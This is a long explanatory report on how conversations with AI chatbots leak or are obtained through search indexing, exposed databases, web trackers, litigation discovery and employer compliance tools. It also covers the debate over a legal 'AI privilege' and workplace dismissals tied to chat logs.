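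People also expose their own chats by accident. Search engines have repeatedly indexed the links that users create to share a conversation. In 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that had become searchable on Google. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that the set included apparent non-disclosure agreements and conversations in which people tried to understand their relationships. The users had ticked a box to make the chats discoverable, so this wasn't a breach in the usual sense, though many probably didn't realize what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option, but the researcher's copy still exists.

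Weeks later, Forbes reported that the same thing had happened to Grok on a larger scale, with Google indexing more than 370,000 conversations. Some marketers were already discussing how to use Grok's public chats to promote businesses (Fortune, 2025). The Claude conversations that surfaced in July 2026 reportedly included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026).

The largest exposures come from databases that companies left open on the internet. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, some containing chat history. By the end of June that year, two researchers had got into McHire, the chatbot system that screens job applicants for McDonald's restaurants, through an account whose password was 123456. They could have reached up to 64 million records. Early in 2026 another researcher gained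 access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. 302.ai, which exposed 17.6 million files in October, is the same kind of intermediary. Customers of such services have to trust the intermediary's security as well as the model provider's.

These totals measure how much somebody could have taken. Paradox.ai, the company behind McHire, said the researchers had opened only a handful of records and that nobody else had gained access. The totals are also in different units (log entries, applications, messages, files), so ranking them would mean little.

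A smaller leak from a customer-service chatbot might be easier for an employer or insurer to use than any of these. Black Hills Information Security's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* describes unprotected databases in which a repair service had kept chat transcripts and call recordings with customers' names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, so nobody would need to work out who was talking. But people tell a repair service much less than they tell Claude or ChatGPT.

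### Trackers on the chatbots' own pages

Chat content also leaks through trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visitors and the success of advertising. Most commercial websites include them, and so do chatbot sites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the web versions of 42 chatbots, some general and some specialized in health, law or education. The study used a browser instrumented to link each outgoing piece of data to the user action that triggered it. On 21 platforms, trackers received the titles of conversations, and on nine they received users' prompts word for word. A substantial number of platforms also sent trackers the user's email address.

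A title can be revealing because assistants usually generate it to summarize the conversation. "Catching up on two missed card payments" would give a lender the most useful part of Marta's chat, and with her email address attached, the lender wouldn't need to work out whose chat it was.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, studied fewer services, nine prominent ones, but included their mobile apps. They too found providers disclosing chat titles, prompts and screenshots, often with persistent identifiers. Some providers put shared conversations on pages without access controls, so a tracker on the page could read the whole exchange. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that six of the nine passed on titles or links, and that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active.

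Neither study shows what the recipients did with the data. Trackers collect a great deal that nobody looks at, and the companies that run them are in advertising, not insurance. But these companies are unusually good at identifying visitors.

### What an underwriter or recruiter would still need

Someone who wanted to use this material in a decision would first have to match it to a named person. Most discussion of re-identification is about working out who wrote a given prompt, but a lender starts with Marta's application and needs to find her prompts, if anyone has them.

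A lender that bought all the conversations Urban collected would find nothing on nearly all its applicants. Even if each of the eight million Urban installations belonged to a different ChatGPT user, they would cover about 1% of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. This is a serious commercial weakness, because credit bureaus have files on most adults. Coverage could improve if brokers pooled their sources or the trackers' owners began selling what they receive, but neither is publicly known to have happened.

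A lender might not need to match every applicant to their chats, though. It could study a panel like MFour's, learn which shopping or browsing habits go with worried questions about debt, and look for those habits in applicants whose chats it has never seen. Marta could then get a worse rate because of other people's conversations, and removing her own data from the collection would not prevent it. This use in lending is speculation, but companies commonly use panels this way in marketing.

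Accuracy is the next obstacle, and probably the most underrated. A prompt shows only what somebody typed, and people often type about others. Marta might ask about her father's diabetes, or help a friend word a letter to a debt collector. Someone else in the household might use her browser. Medical record numbers and diagnosis codes look like text pasted from clinical files, and the finding that most alarmed Dryburgh concerned healthcare workers. An insurer that read such a prompt as the user's own history could charge a nurse for a patient's illness. A careful reader with the complete chat log could often tell whom a prompt was about, but a buyer who gets isolated prompts from a search can't.

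Selling these conversations also requires a willing buyer, and the documented buyers are marketers. Mr Branding (2025), summarizing an investigation by PCMag, reports that the company Profound had been licensing datasets of chatbot prompts to corporate clients for months. Those clients want to know what people ask chatbots about their products, so they have little use for the names of the people asking. Profound answered Dryburgh's public criticism with a cease-and-desist letter. Moonlock's *VPN browser extensions caught spying on the users' AI chats* notes that BiScience names some brands as customers. However, it names them as customers for its products in general, and there is no evidence that they bought chats.

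No insurer, lender or employer is known to have bought chats from any of these sellers, and they have good reasons not to. US lenders must be able to tell a refused applicant why, and citing a chatbot conversation about skipping a payment would bring bad publicity. A broker that sold chats for such decisions might also count as a consumer reporting agency, which has heavy legal duties. The same question arises in the case against Eightfold. Still, Urban's policy didn't identify the "business partners" who could receive its insights. A lender can also buy data for marketing, where fewer of these rules apply, and use it to choose who sees its better offers.

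Much of this doesn't apply to hiring. A recruiter choosing between two candidates doesn't need data on the whole population, a broker or a model. A recruiter who finds an indexed chat while looking up a candidate needn't record having read it, and the candidate would probably never know. Of the exposures described here, old shared links seem the most likely to have already kept someone from getting a job, although no such case has come to light.

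### Lawsuits and regulators

The first identified lawsuit over Urban's copying is *Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security*, which the federal court for Northern California registered on 3 December 2026. The plaintiff, a California resident, accuses the company of intercepting private conversations in real time and profiting from them, and wants to represent other users as a class. No court has ruled on the claims. Antipov cautions that it remains unknown how much data was passed to third parties and on what terms.

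According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing*, a proposed class action, *Couture v. OpenAI Global*, was filed in Southern California on 13 May 2026. It alleges that OpenAI built tracking code from Meta and Google into ChatGPT's website, and that the code sent the two companies the topics of users' queries along with identifying information. The allegation is unproven, but if proved it would be awkward for OpenAI, which tells users that advertisers never see their conversations.

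Suits of this kind often rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against eavesdropping that lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. The closest early ruling came in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that records customers' calls to businesses. In November 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim under the act, which let the case continue without deciding who was right. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that surveyed these cases in May, found rulings for both plaintiffs and defendants and no clear rule.

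Regulators have done less about chats specifically. Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review after the tracker findings by Oliveira and colleagues, Rijo reports. No regulator is known to have acted against Urban or BiScience. Google and Microsoft control the extension stores, and Google's rules already forbid developers to pass user data to data brokers, which makes the "Featured" badge hard to explain. According to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*, Urban's extensions seemed to have gone from the Chrome store after Koi's report but were still available for Edge.

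There is a strong American precedent, although it involved browsing histories rather than chats. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case. The agency alleged that Avast had promised to protect people from tracking while its own software collected their browsing data, which it sold through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. The settlement also banned Avast from selling browsing data for advertising. Urban's conduct is similar enough that a comparable case against it looks quite feasible. Such a case would come late for the people whose chats Urban copied in 2025, because an order against the seller doesn't necessarily reach every company that already has the data.

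## Chats demanded in lawsuits

A party to a US lawsuit can demand chats with AI assistants through discovery, the stage in which each side can require relevant records from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders. In federal civil cases the demand has to be proportionate to the needs of the case, and a judge can restrict who sees the records. But a record isn't exempt just because it is embarrassing or its writer expected nobody else to read it.

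The largest demands for chats so far came from publishers and authors, who wanted millions of conversations and did not care who had written them. An insurer or employer would normally want only the chats of the person it is in a dispute with.

### The OpenAI copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their work, and the evidence for that is in users' conversations. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pre-trial disputes in the cases, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

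The order overrode OpenAI's practice of erasing deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to many businesses that built on OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stores their text.

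District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's decisions, refused to reconsider the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. OpenAI therefore also had to keep deleted chats about debts and diagnoses from users nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

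OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The parties set no date for erasing the remaining chats. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had named, which implies that it can match chats to accounts.

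If Marta deleted a chat about her credit cards in the summer of 2025, OpenAI may still have it. The company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. A court order in another case would presumably count as one.

The publishers also wanted to read chats, first proposing a sample of 1.4 billion and eventually agreeing with OpenAI on 20 million. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI should hand over the whole sample or search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had a specific connection to their claims or works, which would be roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

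Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He found that three safeguards adequately protected privacy: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and imposing a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with each other's records. He also found that conversations unrelated to the publishers' work were relevant because they could support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Finally, he held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method.

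OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, in which an appeals court took the privacy of the people recorded seriously. Stein thought the comparison failed because the calls had been recorded secretly, while ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. Users did voluntarily type their messages to ChatGPT, but none of them chose to show those messages to a newspaper's lawyers.

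OpenAI (2025) made two good points in its appeal brief. The first was that removing names and contact details leaves whatever a person wrote about their finances or immigration status. The second was that Wang had applied a double standard by refusing to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had lawyers to argue for its reporters, but the users had no part in the case and no chance to object.

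Still, the order doesn't expose any named user to an insurer or employer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts would see the data, and that the protective order forbids commercial use. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, told the outlet he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. OpenAI has since complied, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

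On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over another 88 million logs, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they are more likely to contain copies of them. Whitford and Rubenfeld describe the logs as anonymous and say the parties still had to discuss privacy protections. It isn't clear from public reports whether the plaintiffs have received them. OpenAI's running account of the lawsuit, which it updated in the autumn, covers the 20 million logs but doesn't mention the 88 million.

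### Chats written to prepare for a lawsuit

A month after Stein's decision, another judge in the same court relied on it in a case about Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude. Heppner, a former executive, was under investigation for allegedly defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers had not suggested, and later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording the chats, and prosecutors asked the court for permission to read them.

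In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) granted the request. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and Claude isn't a lawyer. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including in connection with litigation. The training argument was weaker than it sounds, because the policy Rakoff cited predated Anthropic's move to opt-out training. Rakoff also cited Stein's ruling for the view that people have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform. Stein had made the point about anonymous logs that only a few lawyers would see, but Rakoff applied it to a named defendant whose chats prosecutors wanted to read.

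Heppner also claimed that the chats were work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side normally can't obtain. Rakoff rejected the claim, holding that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had acted on his own. The result might have been different if his lawyers had told him to use Claude, since it could then arguably have counted as their agent. Heppner could not protect the chats by giving them to his lawyers afterwards.

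On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in an employment case. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, the fuel-equipment maker Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?*. Warner was representing herself, and Gilbarco asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in connection with the suit. Patti (2026) refused the request in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, partly because the company had made it too late.

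Patti also rejected the request on its merits. The federal rule on civil discovery protects documents that a "party" prepares for litigation, so Warner didn't need a lawyer to claim this protection, known as work product. She also didn't lose it by using ChatGPT. Sharing a communication with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but a person loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti described chatbots as "tools, not persons" and wrote that Gilbarco's preoccupation with Warner's use of AI "needs to abate".

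Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, sued his former employer, V2X, in Colorado for discrimination and retaliation. Because he had access to its confidential documents, V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict what he could upload. It didn't ask for the chats themselves. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, decided that work product protection applied to his use of AI, but that he had to name any tool into which he had put confidential information. She also barred him from putting such information into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

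Dominguez Braswell took a much stronger view of users' privacy than Stein or Rakoff. She wrote that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people don't lose all privacy in their email just because Google hosts it. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, which simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them, citing King and colleagues. She was more realistic about why people write what they do, though she drew on cases about government searches, which she acknowledged involve a different legal framework.

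Two state courts sided with Patti and Dominguez Braswell in June 2026. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas Business Court case, the plaintiff had withheld ChatGPT conversations from the defendants. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and ruled that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product if they were written in anticipation of a lawsuit. But he ordered the plaintiff to hand over some pages that didn't qualify and to disclose which of the case's discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

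In the New York case, a dispute over a lending business, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for all the prompts, uploads and replies that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to draft court papers, and for any that mentioned the plaintiffs, the business or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. She left open the possibility of a later order, and warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

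These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers, whereas Warner, Morgan and Recchio were representing themselves in civil cases. The harder question is how to treat someone who has a lawyer in a civil suit and also asks a chatbot about it privately, as many injury claimants probably do. The wording of the civil rule favours protection, because it covers a party's own documents. But Rakoff expressly disagreed with an earlier civil decision that had protected documents a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction, so his reasoning isn't confined to criminal cases. No appeals court had decided any of these cases, and a judge elsewhere could follow either side.

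### Chats about pain, mood and work

Warner's protection came from her lawsuit. Work product covers material that somebody creates because of litigation. Marta's questions about back pain, credit cards and finding a new job had nothing to do with a lawsuit when she typed them. If she later sues the warehouse, it could ask for all three conversations, and neither *Warner* nor *Assini* would help her much in refusing.

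Which chats were relevant would depend on what she claimed. In an injury case, the question about gardening bears on what caused the pain. If she claimed to be unable to work, a disability insurer could use a message about repainting her kitchen. In a suit for wrongful dismissal, evidence that she was already planning to leave could reduce her claim for lost wages. A claim for emotional distress could make months of conversations about her mood relevant, including those about problems that began before she took the job.

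Some of this evidence would deserve consideration. An insurer has a legitimate interest in knowing whether an injury happened at work, and a dated message can be more reliable than either side's memory a year later. It can also help the claimant. If Marta told Claude on the evening of the accident that she had hurt her back lifting a crate, her lawyer would want the chat in evidence. But a chat is easy to misread, because people use assistants to explore possibilities. Asking whether gardening might have caused the pain isn't an admission that it did, and the assistant may have raised the idea first.

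No ruling turned up in which an insurer or employer had sought ordinary chats of this kind in an injury, disability or dismissal case. Warner's and Morgan's employers asked about litigation work. The nearest example is the social media addiction case that TechSpot reported, but the defendants there were neither insurers nor the teenager's employer. Insurers and employers may still be requesting such chats, since lawyers exchange most discovery material without a judge's involvement and most civil cases settle. A damaging chat could therefore lower a settlement offer without appearing in any decision.

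The same order in *Warner* gives a stronger hint about how such a request might go. Gilbarco lost on ChatGPT, but Patti ordered Warner to provide signed releases within two days for the medical records held by her two therapists and a doctor. Warner said her previous lawyer had already obtained the releases, so the ruling didn't fully test whether her therapy was private. Even so, an employer that can obtain a therapist's records has a plausible argument for obtaining relevant chatbot conversations, which have no recognized privilege.

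Lawyers who represent employers and insurers are telling clients to request AI chats in lawsuits. The Connecticut Employment Law Blog says that an employee's AI use is "fair game for discovery" in a discrimination claim and that employers who don't request it may be missing evidence. *From Novelty to Evidence*, by Tyson & Mendes, a firm that defends injury claims, argues that Stein's order could make chats available in personal injury cases, for example as evidence of a claimant's damages or cognitive capacity.

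Tyson & Mendes advise against demanding somebody's entire chatbot history because this invites objections about privacy and burden, particularly in California, where the state constitution protects privacy. They recommend first establishing which assistants the claimant used, through written questions or a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), then requesting chats on defined topics from a defined period. Drawing on *Assini*, Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) similarly advises clients and insurers to ask for specific factual material, find out when the person used AI, and send a notice early in the case requiring them to preserve their chats. After receiving such a notice, Marta couldn't safely delete the conversation about gardening, because a court can penalize a party for destroying evidence.

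Tyson & Mendes also offers a sample request that has the claimant use the chatbot to search their conversations. The claimant pastes in a prompt asking for an "audit report" of every conversation that mentions topics such as pain, treatment, medication, lost wages or settlement. The report should list the dates, quote the person's questions and summarize the chatbot's replies. This is a bad way to collect evidence because an assistant may not be able to search its user's full history, and it can miss or invent conversations. The firm's prompt instructs it not to invent any, but exporting the log and searching the text would be more reliable.

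The sample also covers chats about lawsuits, depositions and whether to hire a lawyer, including any in which the chatbot drafted answers. *Warner* and *Morgan* would protect much of that. A claimant without a lawyer might not know this and might hand over the whole report.

Opposing lawyers mainly seek chats from the claimant because they are hard to get from the AI company. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally forbids companies that store electronic communications to disclose their contents in response to a civil subpoena. For this reason, Tyson & Mendes considers a subpoena to an AI company usually futile. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* says only that the law may prohibit disclosure. How the law applies to chatbots is unsettled because Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind, and Fischer didn't address it in *Assini*. But the law doesn't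 stop a court from ordering Marta to download her own chats and produce them.

US courts generally let parties use what they learn in discovery for other purposes unless a protective order forbids it. An insurer that obtained the chats this way might therefore be able to use them again when Marta next applied for cover. A lawyer might also quote a chat in a public court filing, where a future employer could find it.

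### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman began publicly arguing for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The next month he said in a podcast interview that people, especially young people, were using ChatGPT as a therapist, and that OpenAI could be required to produce their conversations in a lawsuit. The law protects such conversations with a human professional, but for ChatGPT, he said, "we haven't figured that out yet".

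The best legal support for his argument is the history of the psychotherapist privilege. The US Supreme Court recognized it for federal courts in 1996 because effective treatment depends on patients speaking freely. The court extended it to licensed social workers, partly because they treat people who can't afford a psychiatrist. Many people who confide in a chatbot can't afford a psychiatrist or a social worker, so the same concern about unequal protection applies to them. Dominguez Braswell's description of chatbots as products that foster trust and draw out sensitive information also supports his argument, although she didn't propose a new privilege.

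The law professor Ira Robbins made the main objection in a November 2025 essay, *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*. He argues that privileges protect a trusting relationship between people. A lawyer is licensed, owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them, whereas a chatbot has no licence that could be revoked. The 1996 ruling also supports Robbins, because it extended the privilege to social workers on the basis that they were licensed. Legislators could impose duties on providers in exchange for the privilege, but Altman's analogy to doctors and lawyers leaves those duties undefined.

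Privileges also keep relevant evidence out of court, and OpenAI has an interest in keeping some of it out. Bloomberg Law reported that by November 2025, besides the copyright litigation, the company faced at least half a dozen lawsuits alleging that its models were psychologically manipulative and harmful. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he expected plaintiffs in such cases to request chat logs too. If OpenAI could invoke a privilege, it would be harder for them to show how ChatGPT treated other users. If only the user could invoke or waive it, a grieving family might still be able to use a relative's chats, but a plaintiff who wanted chats from thousands of other users would struggle to get them.

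Kriger argued more simply that a company really concerned about privacy would collect less data and delete it sooner. The preservation order partly supports him, because it didn't affect customers whose text OpenAI never stored. For everyone else, the order overrode the promise of deletion. But if OpenAI stored nothing, ordinary users would lose their chat history and the assistant's memory, and many of them want both.

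Even a privilege as strong as the therapist's might not help Marta much. In most American courts, patients who sue over an injury lose at least some protection for records about the condition they have put in dispute. An AI privilege modelled on the therapist's would probably have the same exception, so the warehouse could still demand her chats about her back. The privilege would do more for people whose chats were sought in a case about something else, and for criminal suspects such as Heppner.

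No known bill in Congress or a state legislature would create a general AI privilege. Federal judges can also recognize new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for therapists, but the early ruling in *Heppner* is discouraging. The judges who protected chats relied on existing work product rules.

A privilege also wouldn't stop an underwriter from buying Marta's chats from a data broker, or reading what an app had collected, before deciding whether to offer her a policy. It is a rule of evidence, which lets someone refuse to reveal a communication in legal proceedings. Doctors keep patients' secrets outside court because of separate duties of confidentiality, including medical privacy law. Altman's comparison with doctors would therefore need a second law restricting what providers and buyers could do with chats. People also usually lose a privilege if they voluntarily show the protected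 material to an outsider. If Marta uploaded her chat history to a lender in return for a better rate, she might lose the right to withhold it from the warehouse's lawyers.

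## Employers reading chats on work accounts

An employer that pays for an AI assistant can read what its staff type into it without going through a lawsuit or a data broker, because the provider supplies tools for exporting the conversations.

### What an administrator can see

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* covers ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, for large organizations, schools and universities. These customers can download their members' messages and search them with their own software. At launch, OpenAI listed conversations, uploaded files and memories among the records customers would get. Memories are the quickest to read. If Marta asked about her back on the warehouse's account, the download might include a one-line note about her back.

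Only the owner of a workspace can grant permission to read messages, though ordinary administrators can grant access to narrower logs, such as sign-ins. Marta's shift supervisor would therefore have to persuade someone with access to look at her chats. OpenAI logs every request for the data, but its documentation doesn't mention notifying the employee.

Employees can do little to keep a chat out of the records their employer can download. ChatGPT lets people lock a chat behind a PIN, which stops a colleague from reading it on an unlocked laptop, but messages from locked chats still appear in the employer's logs. Deleted chats also remain available to the employer for a time, according to Cyberhaven, which sells software that collects this data.

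OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them longer to download them continuously, so how long a chat is kept depends mostly on the employer. If the warehouse archives everything for seven years, it could still have Marta's chats long after OpenAI erased them, and a court could order it to produce them.

Most of this data goes to software. OpenAI lists partners that sell tools for finding legal evidence, detecting intruders and stopping confidential data from leaving the company. Nobody at a company with thousands of staff reads every chat. The risk to Marta is that somebody has a reason to search for her name, perhaps because she complained about a manager, and finds her unrelated chats as well.

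The other big providers have similar arrangements. According to Illingworth's summary of Microsoft's documentation in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026), Microsoft's Purview software audits every Copilot interaction, and Microsoft copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox that compliance staff can search. Employers can search Gemini conversations with Google's archiving tool, Vault, and Anthropic has a compliance interface for Claude's Enterprise plan.

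None of these tools reaches a consumer account, but the employer may still control the laptop. Data-loss prevention software can monitor what people do with sensitive data on a device, so it may detect text that someone pastes into their own ChatGPT account. OpenAI also offers Workspace Blocking, which lets a company limit staff to the ChatGPT workspaces it allows. This is a sensible way to keep confidential files out of consumer accounts, but an employee with a private question then has to use the work account or a phone, and many will use whichever is already open.

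### Counting log-ins

The best-documented use of assistant data in employment decisions involves how often people use the tools rather than what they type. In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, according to *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times. Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and that their use of its key tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" that summer.

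Other companies look beyond usage counts. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that KPMG, which already tracked data from tools such as Copilot, made AI use part of its annual performance reviews. Meta planned to assess its staff's "AI-driven impact" from 2026. At Ring, Amazon's home-security business, anyone applying for promotion has to explain how they use AI in their job.

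An employer can't learn about anyone's back pain from a log-in count. The count is also a poor measure of work, since a person can log in every Monday and do nothing useful. Two people familiar with Accenture's policy criticized the tools, some of which were reportedly "broken slop generators". The count could also disadvantage older staff. Executives at the big accounting firms told the Financial Times that senior people were harder to persuade than juniors and often less comfortable with technology.

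Usage targets matter for privacy mainly because they make it harder to keep personal matters off the work assistant, as employees are usually advised to do. That advice is easy to follow if the assistant is optional, but someone whose promotion depends on using it every week will have it open all day and will tend to ask it personal questions too.

### Dismissals over what people typed

On 30 September 2026 Illingworth wrote that nobody had yet shown that an employer had read what an employee typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. A Dutch case reported eight weeks later came very close. According to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026), an employer checked the work laptop of a consultant who was on sick leave, found ChatGPT conversations about negotiating severance pay, and dismissed him immediately. The court held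 that his use of the laptop while on sick leave was blameworthy but not serious enough for instant dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42.

The chats were on a work laptop, but he could have been using either a work account or his own. Either way, the employer had read the other side's preparations for a negotiation, information that companies guard carefully when it is their own.

In a Beijing case, the employer's complaint was about its own data, not the employee's private life. Ms Wu did compliance audits in an insurance company's legal department. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of audit problems, which she had edited herself, to an outside AI tool to analyse the data and make slides. A month later the insurer dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules. According to 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a report by Chinese state radio, the insurer argued that the upload created a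 serious risk of a leak because the platform kept users' data to improve its models. It also argued that Wu had signed confidentiality agreements and attended security training.

The Chaoyang district court ruled the dismissal unlawful and ordered the insurer to keep employing Wu and pay her 46,000 yuan. Wu's managers had recommended AI tools, no company rule banned them, and the insurer had offered no training on their use. The insurer's rules also required intent. The insurer couldn't show that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused any loss, and the court refused to infer a leak merely from the platform's general practice of keeping data. An arbitration panel had earlier sided with Wu, but both sides challenged its decision, according to 央视新闻's *员工用AI做PPT遭辞退，公司被判赔4.6万元* (2026), a state television report.

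A British precedent involved messages between colleagues rather than chats with an assistant. After one report of misuse at a BT contact centre in Dundee, the company went through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge found that the managers responsible had "a completely closed mind". Illingworth points out that BT had still read the messages. Three months of chats with an assistant would usually contain much more about a person's private life than three months of messages to colleagues.

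The employees won all of these cases, but the cases probably overstate how well employees usually fare. Courts don't rule on disputes that are settled quietly, or on missed promotions that the employee never learns the reason for. The cases also come from countries where an employer generally needs a good reason to dismiss someone.

### Why employers look, and why employees object

Employers have a strong case for keeping the records, and security is their best reason. Ms Wu's employer had a reasonable worry but lost because it hadn't made a rule. A company can't prevent leaks like the one at 302.ai without knowing what its staff upload. Some employers also have a legal duty to keep records. US securities firms, for example, must preserve business communications, and regulators have fined them heavily for letting staff use WhatsApp. Employers also have to investigate when one employee accuses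 another of harassment or fraud, and the evidence may be in a chat.

The argument from ownership is weaker. The company pays for the assistant, so it can decide what it is for, and an employee who uses it to plan a move to a competitor can hardly be shocked if the company finds out. But paying for the assistant doesn't explain why the company needs to know about Marta's back, just as owning the office toilets doesn't justify monitoring employees in them.

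On the other side, Illingworth lists examples of what employees bring to a work assistant, including health questions, a job application and a grievance about a manager. The list is illustrative and not based on survey data, but it is believable because these matters often arise at work. An employee who asks how to request lighter duties, for example, is asking about both health and work. Grievances are the most awkward case, since the person asking to see the log may be the person the grievance is about.

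Security checks and personnel decisions need different access. Software can block an upload of customer records without showing a manager an employee's conversations. But the same chat records can serve both purposes, and OpenAI's permissions control only who can open them, not what the employer then does with them.

### Limits in Europe

European law allows monitoring but makes employers justify it. They need a legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and must normally tell staff in advance and choose the least intrusive method that works. The leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017, concerned a work messaging account, a close parallel to a work account for an AI assistant. A company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions, then recorded his messages, including intimate ones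 to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use. The company had banned such use, but the court still found a violation of his right to privacy, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he knew how far the monitoring would go or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method.

Monitoring can cause an employer trouble even when it collects no content. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* describes a decision of 7 July 2026 in which a court in The Hague set aside a dismissal based on covert analysis of when an employee logged in and out. The court found that the analysis lacked an adequate legal basis and was not proportionate, and added that being off the company network doesn't prove that someone isn't working. Accenture is in a better position because it told its senior staff about the counting, but it still exempted staff in 12 European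 countries. Data protection and labour law are the obvious reasons, but European law can't explain every exemption, because Accenture also exempted its US federal contracts division.

In several European countries employers also have to deal with works councils, which staff elect to represent them. German law gives the council a say, and in practice often a veto, over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees were using their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did. By the same reasoning, a council should have a say over work accounts whose logs the employer can download.

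The United Kingdom may tighten its rules on workplace monitoring. A government consultation that closed on 30 September 2026 set out options ranging from guidance to a statutory code of practice or a duty on employers to consult unions before introducing monitoring technology.

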